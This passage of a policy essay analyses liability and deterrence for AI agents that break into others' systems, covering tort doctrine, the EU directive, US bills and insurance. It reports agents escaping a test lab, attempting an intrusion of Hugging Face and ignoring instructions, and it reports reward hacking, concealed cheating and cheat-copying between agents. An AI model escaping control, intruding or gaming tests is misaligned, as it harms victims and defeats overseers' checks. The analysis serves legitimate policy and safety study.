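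A legislature could also settle the matter itself. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous. According to the institute's summary, though, the developer would be strictly liable only if its model caused catastrophic harm. A break-in whose main cost is investigators' fees would be hard to classify as catastrophic.

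### When an agent is a defective product

Product liability concerns the product sold rather than the activity. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, published in 1965, makes a commercial seller liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care.

A victim first has to show that an agent is a product. The *Restatement (Third)* defines products mainly as tangible things, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. Judges are reluctant to apply product liability to ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants.

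That may be changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. An agent that breaks into a server should be easier to treat as a product than a chatbot, because the victim is complaining about what the software did to a machine, not the ideas it expressed.

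The victim also has to show a defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and many states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. California allows either test, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its Supreme Court reserved the consumer-expectation test for failures that people can judge from ordinary experience, such as a car exploding at a traffic light.

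Suppose the freight company had bought access to its agent from a developer. The developer would argue that an agent's behaviour is too technical for the consumer expectations test. The shipping firm could answer that nobody needs an expert to know that a program compiling a price report should not log in with a stranger's password. The firm's answer seems right to me, but a cautious judge might still require the risk-utility test. The firm would then have to propose a better design, such as an agent that refuses to use any password its user did not supply.

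Weighing a design's costs and benefits is close to the test for negligence, so strict liability for a bad design is less strict than its name suggests. Liability is much stricter for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. If an agent attacks an outsider despite being trained not to, courts would probably call the problem a design defect, because every copy of the model has the same tendencies and manufacturing defects usually affect only a few items. The victim might still argue that it is a manufacturing defect, because the agent departed from its intended design.

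The shipping firm's lack of a contract with the developer would not matter. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft apparently fell out, and the car veered across the road into another vehicle. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other vehicle sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product before choosing it. The victim of an agent's break-in is also a bystander who had no chance to inspect the product.

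Product liability generally covers injury and damage to other property, so a firm that lost only the secrecy of its prices would do no better than in negligence. Hugging Face could point to the changes in its code as property damage. But a more basic problem is that Section 402A applies to people who sell products. The research model behind most of the attack was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI lost control of in its own laboratory and had not sold to anyone.

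The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would have removed some of these difficulties. It includes separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers for harm to a "business or consumer". The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) describes four routes to liability under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. It also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

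In the copy on congress.wiki, a victim who would normally have to offer an alternative design to support a design claim doesn't have to if the existing design is "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects. That would help a victim who can show what an agent did but can't find the fault in a model made of billions of numbers. But the inference is about a defect that existed at the time of "sale or distribution", so it would again be hard to apply to an unreleased research model.

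### The European directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 settles that software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

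A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's cybersecurity and any ability it has to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale.

The rules on evidence may matter even more to a victim. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an agent, that could mean transcripts of what it did. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

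A further presumption applies when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded that defence. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly use this defence for an agent's general tendency to break into systems, though it might for a newly discovered cause.

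The directive does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened five months before it takes effect. Even if the same attack took place in 2027, Hugging Face could not claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons. The directive also excludes damage to professional data and to property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes, such as Hugging Face's servers. It does not cover pure economic loss, such as the cost of investigators.

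A private user of Hugging Face's site would have a better chance, but only if the agents had destroyed or corrupted personal files, not just read them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Those users are natural persons, but leaking an image does not destroy or corrupt it, so they would need to show something like a medically recognised psychological injury, or turn to data protection law.

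Even a user who suffered damage of a kind the law covers would face another obstacle, because the model was never for sale. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. An American laboratory testing its own model on American servers has probably not put it into service. A laboratory testing in Dublin might have, though it would argue that an experiment is not yet commercial use.

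So the directive is designed for other cases, such as when an agent that a company sells to the public deletes a customer's family photographs. It also covers injuries. If a marketed agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient was injured as a result, the patient could sue the developer without proving carelessness, but the hospital could not, because it is an organisation.

### The proposal that Europe withdrew

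In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims the product rules leave out. It would have let businesses as well as individuals claim for any damage that national law recognises. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and later withdrew the proposal.

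It would have helped a victim like Hugging Face only modestly. A company that can show somebody ignored an alert already has good evidence of fault, and national courts would still have decided whether it could recover economic loss. A model under test also might not have counted as high-risk.

The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), said that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law. He said they were concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin in October that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous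 agents.

Virkkunen has a point about prevention. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Uuk cited a report that the Commission had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But a fine doesn't compensate the company whose server an agent entered. The members of parliament are right that the AI Act leaves this gap, though reviving the 2022 text would fill only part of it.

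### Two drafts in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators liable for what they build. Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, think existing liability law can do this. In the same article, Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody liable. His warning is too strong where a company was careless, because negligence still applies, but it fairly describes a break-in that happens despite reasonable care.

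Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act addresses that case (Targeted News Service). The developer would pay for harm its agents cause, even if it had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the Act would make it easier for third parties (people with no contract with the developer) to sue. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, and it is not law.

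The SAFE AI Act is also a discussion draft, published in the first week of December by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This wording is unusual because it explicitly makes companies pay for unintended actions, whereas a lack of intent protects them under the CFAA. Liability is a small part of the bill, which would also create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

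A rule of this kind would work differently for Hugging Face and for the shipping firm. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so Hugging Face would know which company to sue. In the freight example, the company that trained the model would pay for a break-in that Ruth could have prevented by reporting an alert. That is convenient for the shipping firm, but the freight company would have much less reason to be careful unless the developer could recover some of the money from it.

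Either victim would also need the law to define "harm" broadly enough to cover the loss. If a strict liability rule covered only injury and property damage, the shipping firm would recover nothing even if it proved that an agent had copied its prices.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which uses a different standard. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a developer with good controls could still avoid paying damages. But the bill is broader in other ways. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would cover operators as well as developers and create criminal as well as civil liability. Because people could go to prison under the bill, a standard based on reasonable limits is easier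 to defend than strict liability would be.

### What strict liability might discourage

Developers of open-weight models would be the most exposed under these proposals. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor it, update every copy or switch it off. Making the developer pay indefinitely for harm caused by any copy could end such releases, including those that researchers and small companies depend on. The European directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who publishes a model for free, but probably not a company that gives one away to win customers for its other services. I think that distinction is sensible, because giving up the ability to recall a dangerous product is a reason for more caution before release, and a company that profits from the release can buy insurance.

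An American court may also have trouble reaching a developer abroad. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act, the bill would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering its system there. That would work for a company that wants American customers, but not for an anonymous group that posts its system online.

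Many proposals also try to spare smaller firms, which a single large judgment could bankrupt. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill applies only to frontier developers and excludes startups, university researchers, deployers and end users. Its separate product liability bill would void any contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability onto another business, according to the institute's summary. These provisions would reassure a startup that builds on another company's model. But victims can suffer the same harm whatever the developer's size, and if a small company trained a capable agent of its own that disabled a hospital, the patients would have to prove negligence or a defect.

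Deciding who should pay is harder when someone else has changed the model. The European directive treats a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as its manufacturer. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would release the developer only if a third party had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. People routinely strip the safety training from open-weight models, and a developer can easily foresee this, so under the bill it might remain liable even for changes it had expressly forbidden.

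A deployer can also change what an agent does without changing the model. In Irregular's experiments, agents with ordinary office tasks began hacking after receiving instructions that encouraged them to persist, though nobody had changed the underlying models. I doubt that a court would call such an instruction a substantial alteration, since developers sell agents for customers to instruct. A fairer approach is to let the victim recover in full from either the developer or the deployer, and then divide the cost between them. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would do roughly this, by allowing courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable and basing each one's share on its contribution to the harm.

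The most serious worry is that strict liability would discourage safety tests. A developer that had to pay for every accident in a test might run fewer tests, avoid the hardest ones or release the model without knowing what it could do. It might also be slower to tell a victim about an intrusion the victim had not noticed.

The usual reply is that a developer that skips a test will pay for the accident later, when customers are using the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) similarly argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. The argument is convincing only if the developer is also strictly liable after release. A law that imposed strict liability for laboratory accidents but only negligence liability for released models would make testing relatively more expensive. Existing product liability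 has the opposite gap, because it applies to models a company has sold but not to one that escapes from a test.

Lawmakers could exempt tests from strict liability if they meet a high standard of isolation. Testers would have a reason to disconnect the network properly, and useful research would not carry an unlimited risk. But if the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about, the victim would again have no one to sue, which is the situation strict liability was supposed to cover. A narrower exemption could protect a careful tester from fines and punitive damages while leaving it liable for the victim's actual losses.

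## Whom a penalty can move, and how large it must be

A company liable for its agents' break-ins will spend money on preventing them only if it expects to pay often enough, and to pay most of what they cost. The standard account of this calculation, the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For somebody indifferent to risk, a penalty deters if its size multiplied by the chance of conviction exceeds the gain. If a thief expects to make $1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of conviction, only a penalty worth more than $10,000 will deter him.

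Becker also asks how much punishment is worth its cost. He defines the loss to society as the net harm from offences plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Police and courts are expensive, but a fine costs society very little because somebody else receives the money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can therefore save money by catching fewer of them and imposing larger fines on those it catches. Experienced judges have tended to disagree because they think offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In Becker's model, that is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

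In an unmotivated intrusion, the company's gain is the money or time it saved earlier by leaving out a precaution. Nobody gains from the intrusion itself the way a thief gains from a theft, so a penalty has to outweigh the saving.

### Who has something to lose

The idea that punishment is wasted on those it can't deter goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who gave the insane as an example in 1789 (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). Fines can't deter an AI agent either, because it owns nothing and can't keep anything it gains. But the people and companies around it do have something to lose. The developer can change how it trains and tests the model, the deployer can limit what the agent can access, and an insurer can charge careless customers more.

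Shavell's analysis of vicarious liability helps to decide who should pay. Making one party pay for harm done by another works best when the party that does the harm has few assets compared with the damage it might cause, and the party that pays has plenty of money and can control the other's behaviour. A large construction firm can supervise the small plumbing company it hires, but a homeowner has little idea whether a national pest-control company is doing its job properly. A dentist who rents an agent from a large AI company is much like the homeowner. Penalising the dentist would do little to improve the agent, although it might make the dentist more careful about handing over passwords.

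Government bodies respond less predictably to penalties. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors note that immunity often protects governments and their officials from damages claims. Even when a claim succeeds, taxpayers usually pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a body like the UK AI Security Institute little reason to monitor its agents, and direct orders from ministers may work better.

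### What a firm saves by being careful

Suppose a firm is planning a test campaign, a large batch of test runs for a new agent. There is a 5% chance that the agent will break into somebody else's system during the campaign, which would cost the victims $10 million. Spending $300,000 on an isolated network and somebody to watch the alerts would cut that chance to 1%. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the cost, would then fall from $500,000 to $100,000. Society would avoid $400,000 of expected harm for $300,000, so the precaution is worth buying, and a court using the Hand formula would expect the firm to buy it.

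Assume that the firm is strictly liable, so it must pay for every intrusion that investigators trace to it. If they trace all of them, the firm saves the same $400,000 in expected damages and buys the precaution. If they trace only 40%, it saves

4% × $10 million × 40% = $160,000,

and skips the precaution. Nobody at the firm has to want an intrusion for this to happen. A manager who compares the two figures will simply find that the isolated network doesn't pay for itself.

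A negligence rule would not solve the problem. A firm that took the precaution would owe nothing and so avoid all its expected damages, but these are only $200,000 when the chance of tracing is 40%.

Under strict liability, the firm buys the precaution only if it expects to pay at least 75% of the harm its agents cause. Better logs and agent identifiers would raise that share by making intrusions easier to trace, but the share also depends on how much of their losses victims can recover. If investigators trace 80% of intrusions and courts allow victims to recover 80% of their losses, the firm expects to pay 64% of the harm and skips the precaution. The rule against recovering pure economic loss could easily reduce recovery that much, because much of the cost of an intrusion is investigators' fees and lost business.

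Shavell shows that courts can estimate each victim's loss, provided the estimates are right on average, because the firm decides on its precautions before it knows how bad an intrusion will be. If half of all intrusions cost $2 million and the rest $18 million, charging $10 million for each would give the firm the same reason to be careful as charging the actual loss. This is useful when an agent has copied secrets that are hard to value.

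### Multiplying the damages

Shavell's remedy for poor tracing is to divide the damages by the chance of a successful claim. If that chance is 40%, the court divides the $10 million by 0.4 and charges the firm $25 million. The precaution then saves the firm 4% × $25 million × 40% = $400,000, as it would if investigators traced every intrusion.

Lawyers would call the extra $15 million punitive damages, although its purpose here is to make up for the cases that nobody traced. California allows punitive damages for a tort only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A plaintiff will rarely be able to prove any of these after an intrusion that nobody wanted, so a legislature would probably have to authorise the multiplier.

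The extra money should also go to the state. A company that received $25 million for a $10 million loss would have little reason to protect its passwords, and might even profit from leaving them exposed.

The multiplier depends on the chance that an intrusion is traced, which is very hard to know. Courts see the intrusions that investigators have traced, but nobody has a count of the rest. If the true chance is 40% and the court assumes 80%, it will charge $12.5 million, and the firm will save only $200,000 by being careful. If the court assumes 20%, it will charge $50 million and could deter the firm from running useful tests. The chance also varies from one firm to another. A large developer that keeps full transcripts is easier to trace than somebody running a downloaded model at home, so a court that used a single multiplier would overcharge the developer.

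A government can instead raise the chance of detection, for example by auditing test records. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the economics of using inspectors, auditors and police to find violators. In the example, an audit programme that raised the chance from 40% to just over 75% would be enough to deter without any multiplier. The programme would cost public money and need staff who can interpret millions of words of agent transcripts.

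### A lower penalty for companies that report

Heavy damages give a company a strong reason to keep quiet about an intrusion that only it has noticed. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging offenders who report themselves about as much as they could expect to pay if they stayed silent. Reporting then costs them no more than silence, the state saves the cost of finding them, and the penalty deters as well as before.

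In the example, a firm that conceals an intrusion has a 40% chance of paying $25 million, so it expects to pay $10 million. The law can charge a firm that reports the intrusion $10 million, which equals the victims' loss, and charge the extra $15 million only to firms caught concealing one. Since the expected payment is then the same either way, the saving in legal fees might be enough to persuade the firm to report. The precaution still saves the firm an expected 4% × $10 million = $400,000.

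A larger discount would bring in more reports but could make firms careless. If reporting cost only $5 million, the precaution would save a firm that planned to report everything just $200,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so the firm would skip it. In this example, the charge for reporting must be at least $7.5 million to make the precaution worthwhile. A discount also can't make up for a weak penalty. If concealing firms paid only the ordinary $10 million when caught, concealment would have an expected cost of $4 million. To get firms to report, the law would have to cut the charge for reporting to that level, and the precaution would then save only $160,000.

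Real firms know more about their chance of discovery than this model allows. A firm whose agents left few traces might put that chance at 20%, expect to pay $5 million, and therefore stay silent. Another might wait until investigators were close and then report to get the discount. The law could reduce the discount for each day a firm delays after learning of the intrusion. That would have mattered in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew for 29 days before it told Australia.

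The charge should also rise with how long the intrusion lasts and how much harm it does. If every break-in cost the firm the same amount, the firm would have no financial reason to act quickly to stop an agent that was already inside someone else's server.

A discount for reporting might discourage firms from searching their old test records, since a firm that finds an intrusion must either pay for it or conceal it. Any duty to review the records would therefore need its own penalty.

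### Whether to run the test at all

So far the firm has only had to decide how carefully to run its campaign. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) introduced the distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. For example, the owner of a vicious dog may avoid being negligent by keeping it on a leash, but still walk it more often than if they had to pay for every bite.

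Suppose investigators now trace every intrusion and the campaign is worth $350,000 to the firm. Under negligence, the firm spends $300,000 on the precaution and owes nothing if an agent breaks out anyway. It makes $50,000, so it runs the campaign. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $100,000 for harm the precaution doesn't prevent. It would lose $50,000, so it cancels. If the campaign benefits nobody else, cancelling is the right result, because the campaign would cost society $400,000 in precautions and expected harm but produce only $350,000.

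Courts could avoid the difference by asking under negligence whether the firm should have run the campaign at all. Shavell explains that they seldom do because they would need to know how much each use of a dangerous thing was worth to its user, and how often that person had used it before. An engineer can tell a judge whether a test machine should have had a route to the internet, but it would be much harder to say whether a developer's last thousand test runs were worth the risk. Courts do sometimes make this kind of judgement in extreme cases. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* says that driving on an icy mountain road can be negligent, however carefully the person drives, if there is no good reason to use that road.

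Ayres and Balkin want the law to make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they create, including the risk of choosing to use AI at all. They mostly rely on a standard of reasonable care, but on Shavell's analysis strict liability suits that aim better. Under a reasonable care standard, a company that always takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, however many agents it runs.

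Strict liability also avoids some of the harm that unclear standards cause. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, the best level of care costs 3 units and a wastefully high level costs 5. But courts sometimes misjudge how much care a firm took, and they are more likely to wrongly find it negligent if it took the best level than if it took the wasteful one. With that risk included, the best level costs the firm about 6.3 units and the wasteful level about 5.5, so the firm chooses the wasteful one. Developers face this problem now because nobody yet knows what a court will consider reasonable care in testing an agent.

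Strict liability can lead a firm to cancel a worthwhile test when some of the benefits go to other people. Suppose the campaign, worth $350,000 to the firm, would also produce safety findings worth $80,000 to the public. Its total value of $430,000 would exceed its full cost of $400,000, but the firm would still cancel because it can't collect the $80,000. A government that wants such tests could pay for the findings. That seems better than excusing the firm from the damage, because the firm would still have to pay for any harm an escape caused.

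### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose the firm has only $4 million, so it can't lose more than that whatever a court orders. Even if investigators trace every intrusion, the precaution saves the firm just 4% × $4 million = $160,000, so the firm again skips it. Shavell stresses that a judgment-proof firm like this has too little reason to be careful, as well as too little money to pay its victims.

| Situation, under strict liability | What the firm saves by taking the $300,000 precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
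|---|---|---|
| Every intrusion traced | $400,000 | Yes |
| 40% traced | $160,000 | No |
| 40% traced, damages multiplied by 2.5 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Every intrusion traced, firm has $4 million | $160,000 | No |
| 40% traced, damages multiplied by 2.5, firm has $4 million | $64,000 | No |

Multiplying the damages adds no deterrence for a firm that cannot pay even the ordinary amount. If 40% of attacks are traced, the multiplier gives a firm enough reason to take the precaution only if the firm has at least $18.75 million to lose. Becker's low-cost combination of rare convictions and large fines therefore works poorly on small firms. The largest AI companies can easily pay $25 million, but they could also cause losses far greater than their assets. A company can weaken deterrence further by moving its money to a parent company and running the agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

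Shavell discusses several remedies. A government could bar firms with few assets from the activity, but that would also exclude a small firm whose tests are valuable and quite safe. It could require particular precautions directly, but a regulator may not know which ones are worth their cost. Criminal penalties can influence people who have no money to lose, but computer-crime laws rarely apply to someone who never intended a break-in. The remaining remedy is to require firms to buy insurance.

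### Insurance and what it leaves out

The firm with $4 million would not choose to buy full insurance. Without the precaution or insurance, it expects to lose $200,000 per campaign. Taking the precaution and insuring against the remaining $100,000 of expected harm would cost it $400,000, even if the insurer charged nothing for its own expenses.

Compulsory insurance changes the decision if the insurer can check what the firm does. An insurer covering the full $10 million would have to charge about $500,000 for a careless campaign and $100,000 for a careful one. The firm would save $400,000 in premiums by spending $300,000, so it would take the precaution. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them the same premium. The firm then gains nothing from the precaution and will skip it, although the high premium might discourage it from running the campaign.

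Insurers may find AI agents hard to price. They have little history to work from, and published tests give very different rates of attack. Many customers may also use the same model, so a new tendency in that model could cause claims from hundreds of deployers in the same week. A house fire in one town, by contrast, does not make a fire in another more likely.

Compulsory insurance is also useless if the policy doesn't cover the event. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured expected or intended, and California law forbids insurers to cover a policyholder's wilful acts. Neither rule should normally apply to an unmotivated intrusion, because nobody at the company meant it to happen. But if a plaintiff persuades a court to treat an agent's apparent purpose as the company's own, the insurer has an argument for refusing to pay, and the plaintiff could win the case but be unable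 to collect. Victims of a firm with few assets are therefore safer relying on negligence or strict liability, even where the agent's log looks like strong evidence of intent.

California also bars insurers from paying punitive damages. That means the company bears the punishment, but it makes the multiplier unreliable for small firms, which would have to pay the extra $15 million themselves.

The victim's own insurance may have a different gap. After the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The insurers blamed Russia and invoked an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company outside any military conflict, and the parties later settled. By then, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its insurers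 to exclude losses from serious state-backed attacks in standalone cyber policies and to set out how they would decide which state was responsible.

An intrusion by a private company's test agent is not an act of war, so a war exclusion in the victim's insurance shouldn't apply. But the victim may need money long before anyone knows whose agent it was. Hugging Face spent a week without knowing whether it was dealing with a criminal or a company. A wrong early attribution to a state could delay payment. The law firm Vorys, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, advises companies to look for gaps between their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies.

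### Risks too large to insure

No company or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and there might be no working court to order the payment. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters of this kind. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes collecting the money earlier, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for.

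The running example shows how the simplest version would work. Suppose a campaign without the precaution has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $100,000, but the firm will never pay that amount because the disaster would bankrupt it. A court can instead add $2 million to the damages for every ordinary intrusion. The campaign has a 5% chance of causing one, so the firm expects to pay an extra $100,000 per campaign. If the precaution reduces the chances of a disaster and an intrusion by the same proportion, it now saves the firm $480,000 instead of $400,000.

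The proposal depends on ordinary intrusions and disasters having the same causes. A firm might find a cheap way to stop its agents from stealing passwords, which is what usually gets it sued, without making a disaster any less likely. It would save $80,000 in punitive damages, but the public would be no safer and might be worse off, because small accidents are a useful warning. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies could have strong incentives to remove such warnings. He proposes that damages depend heavily on how closely the harm is linked to the uninsurable risk. Courts would award higher damages when an agent took over another company's servers and resisted removal than when one jumped the queue at a gym. This is a sensible refinement, but courts would have to judge the link as well as the size of the risk.

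Nobody has good evidence for a figure like one in ten million. Two experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand, which in the example would turn $2 million into $2 billion. American constitutional law may also be an obstacle. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's damages would go further by charging a company for harm that has not happened. A civil penalty set by statute would avoid some of these problems.

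Weil now proposes combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the amount of insurance required would rise with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The combination is stronger than any one part because punitive damages alone cannot influence a firm that has no assets left to lose.

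Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give tort law a smaller role, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem of advanced AI. Weil has the better argument about frequent, traceable harms, because a company usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions are worth taking. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because setting sensible damages would require an official or a court to estimate the danger in advance, which is much of what a regulator would do.

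### Penalties in training

A developer can't fine an agent, but it can lower the agent's score in training. The arithmetic is similar to Becker's. Suppose that a task is impossible, an honest attempt scores 0, and cheating scores 1 if the checker misses it. If the checker catches 40% of cheats and also scores them 0, cheating scores 0.6 on average and training will reinforce it. An agent that is caught does no worse than if it had been honest. A caught cheat would have to score below −1.5 before cheating scored less on average than honesty. The developer could also reward the agent for reporting that it can't do the task.

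Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, which makes honest reports especially useful. But harsher scoring in training is risky. Like multiplied damages, a penalty rewards concealment as well as honesty whenever the checker is imperfect. One OpenAI model, for example, learned to cheat without mentioning it.

*Law-Following AI* calls for agents built to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. O'Keefe and his co-authors contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would leave the person they work for worse off. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit has the same attitude. Training an agent only to minimise the developer's legal bills might produce a henchman. If 40% of break-ins were traced, such an agent would expect no penalty for most of them and would have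 a good reason to delete the logs.

The comparison with henchmen doesn't quite fit the 2026 intrusions, because the agents at Hugging Face were ignoring OpenAI's instructions and their actions did not benefit the company. But *Law-Following AI* covers this case too. Even a completely honest developer that wants its agent to follow the law may fail to make it do so, because current training methods do not guarantee that an agent will do what its developer intends.

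The proposal has a considerable advantage where nobody has a guilty mind, because an agent can follow a rule against entering computers without permission whether or not it can intend anything. O'Keefe and co-authors suggest that lawmakers could write versions of existing offences for AI agents, leaving out the mental state or replacing it with an objective test. They would also require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in the most sensitive government jobs. They are less sure what to require of private companies, and accept that an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may turn out to be illegal. Otherwise it might refuse a great deal of ordinary work because the law is unsettled.

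### What agents learn from a punished cheat

Human offenders often learn from seeing others punished. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI agents do too. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. It was told not to tailor its code to the tests and to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

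In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat deterred other agents much less than one might expect. In one experiment, a second AI reviewed the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated themselves. In another, Vaid added a line to the record of an accepted cheat, stating that an audit had reversed the decision and that the teammate responsible "was penalized". Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat after reading that a teammate had been penalized for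 it.

Vaid suggests a plausible reason, that the record describes the method as well as the verdict. Every honest solution failed, and the teammate's code showed a way to pass. Publicising a punishment could therefore backfire with agents if it also publicises the technique. The experiment can't isolate the penalty's effect, because the same line announced both the penalty and the reversal. The agents reading it also faced no penalty themselves.

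Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In another experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had seen an empty record. The gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's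 notes. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be an easy and useful precaution.

These were programming exercises, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Writing code to satisfy a broken test is also much less serious than breaking into a company. But the setting resembles the one at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents with impossible tasks shared their methods on a message board.

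### How far good behaviour carries over

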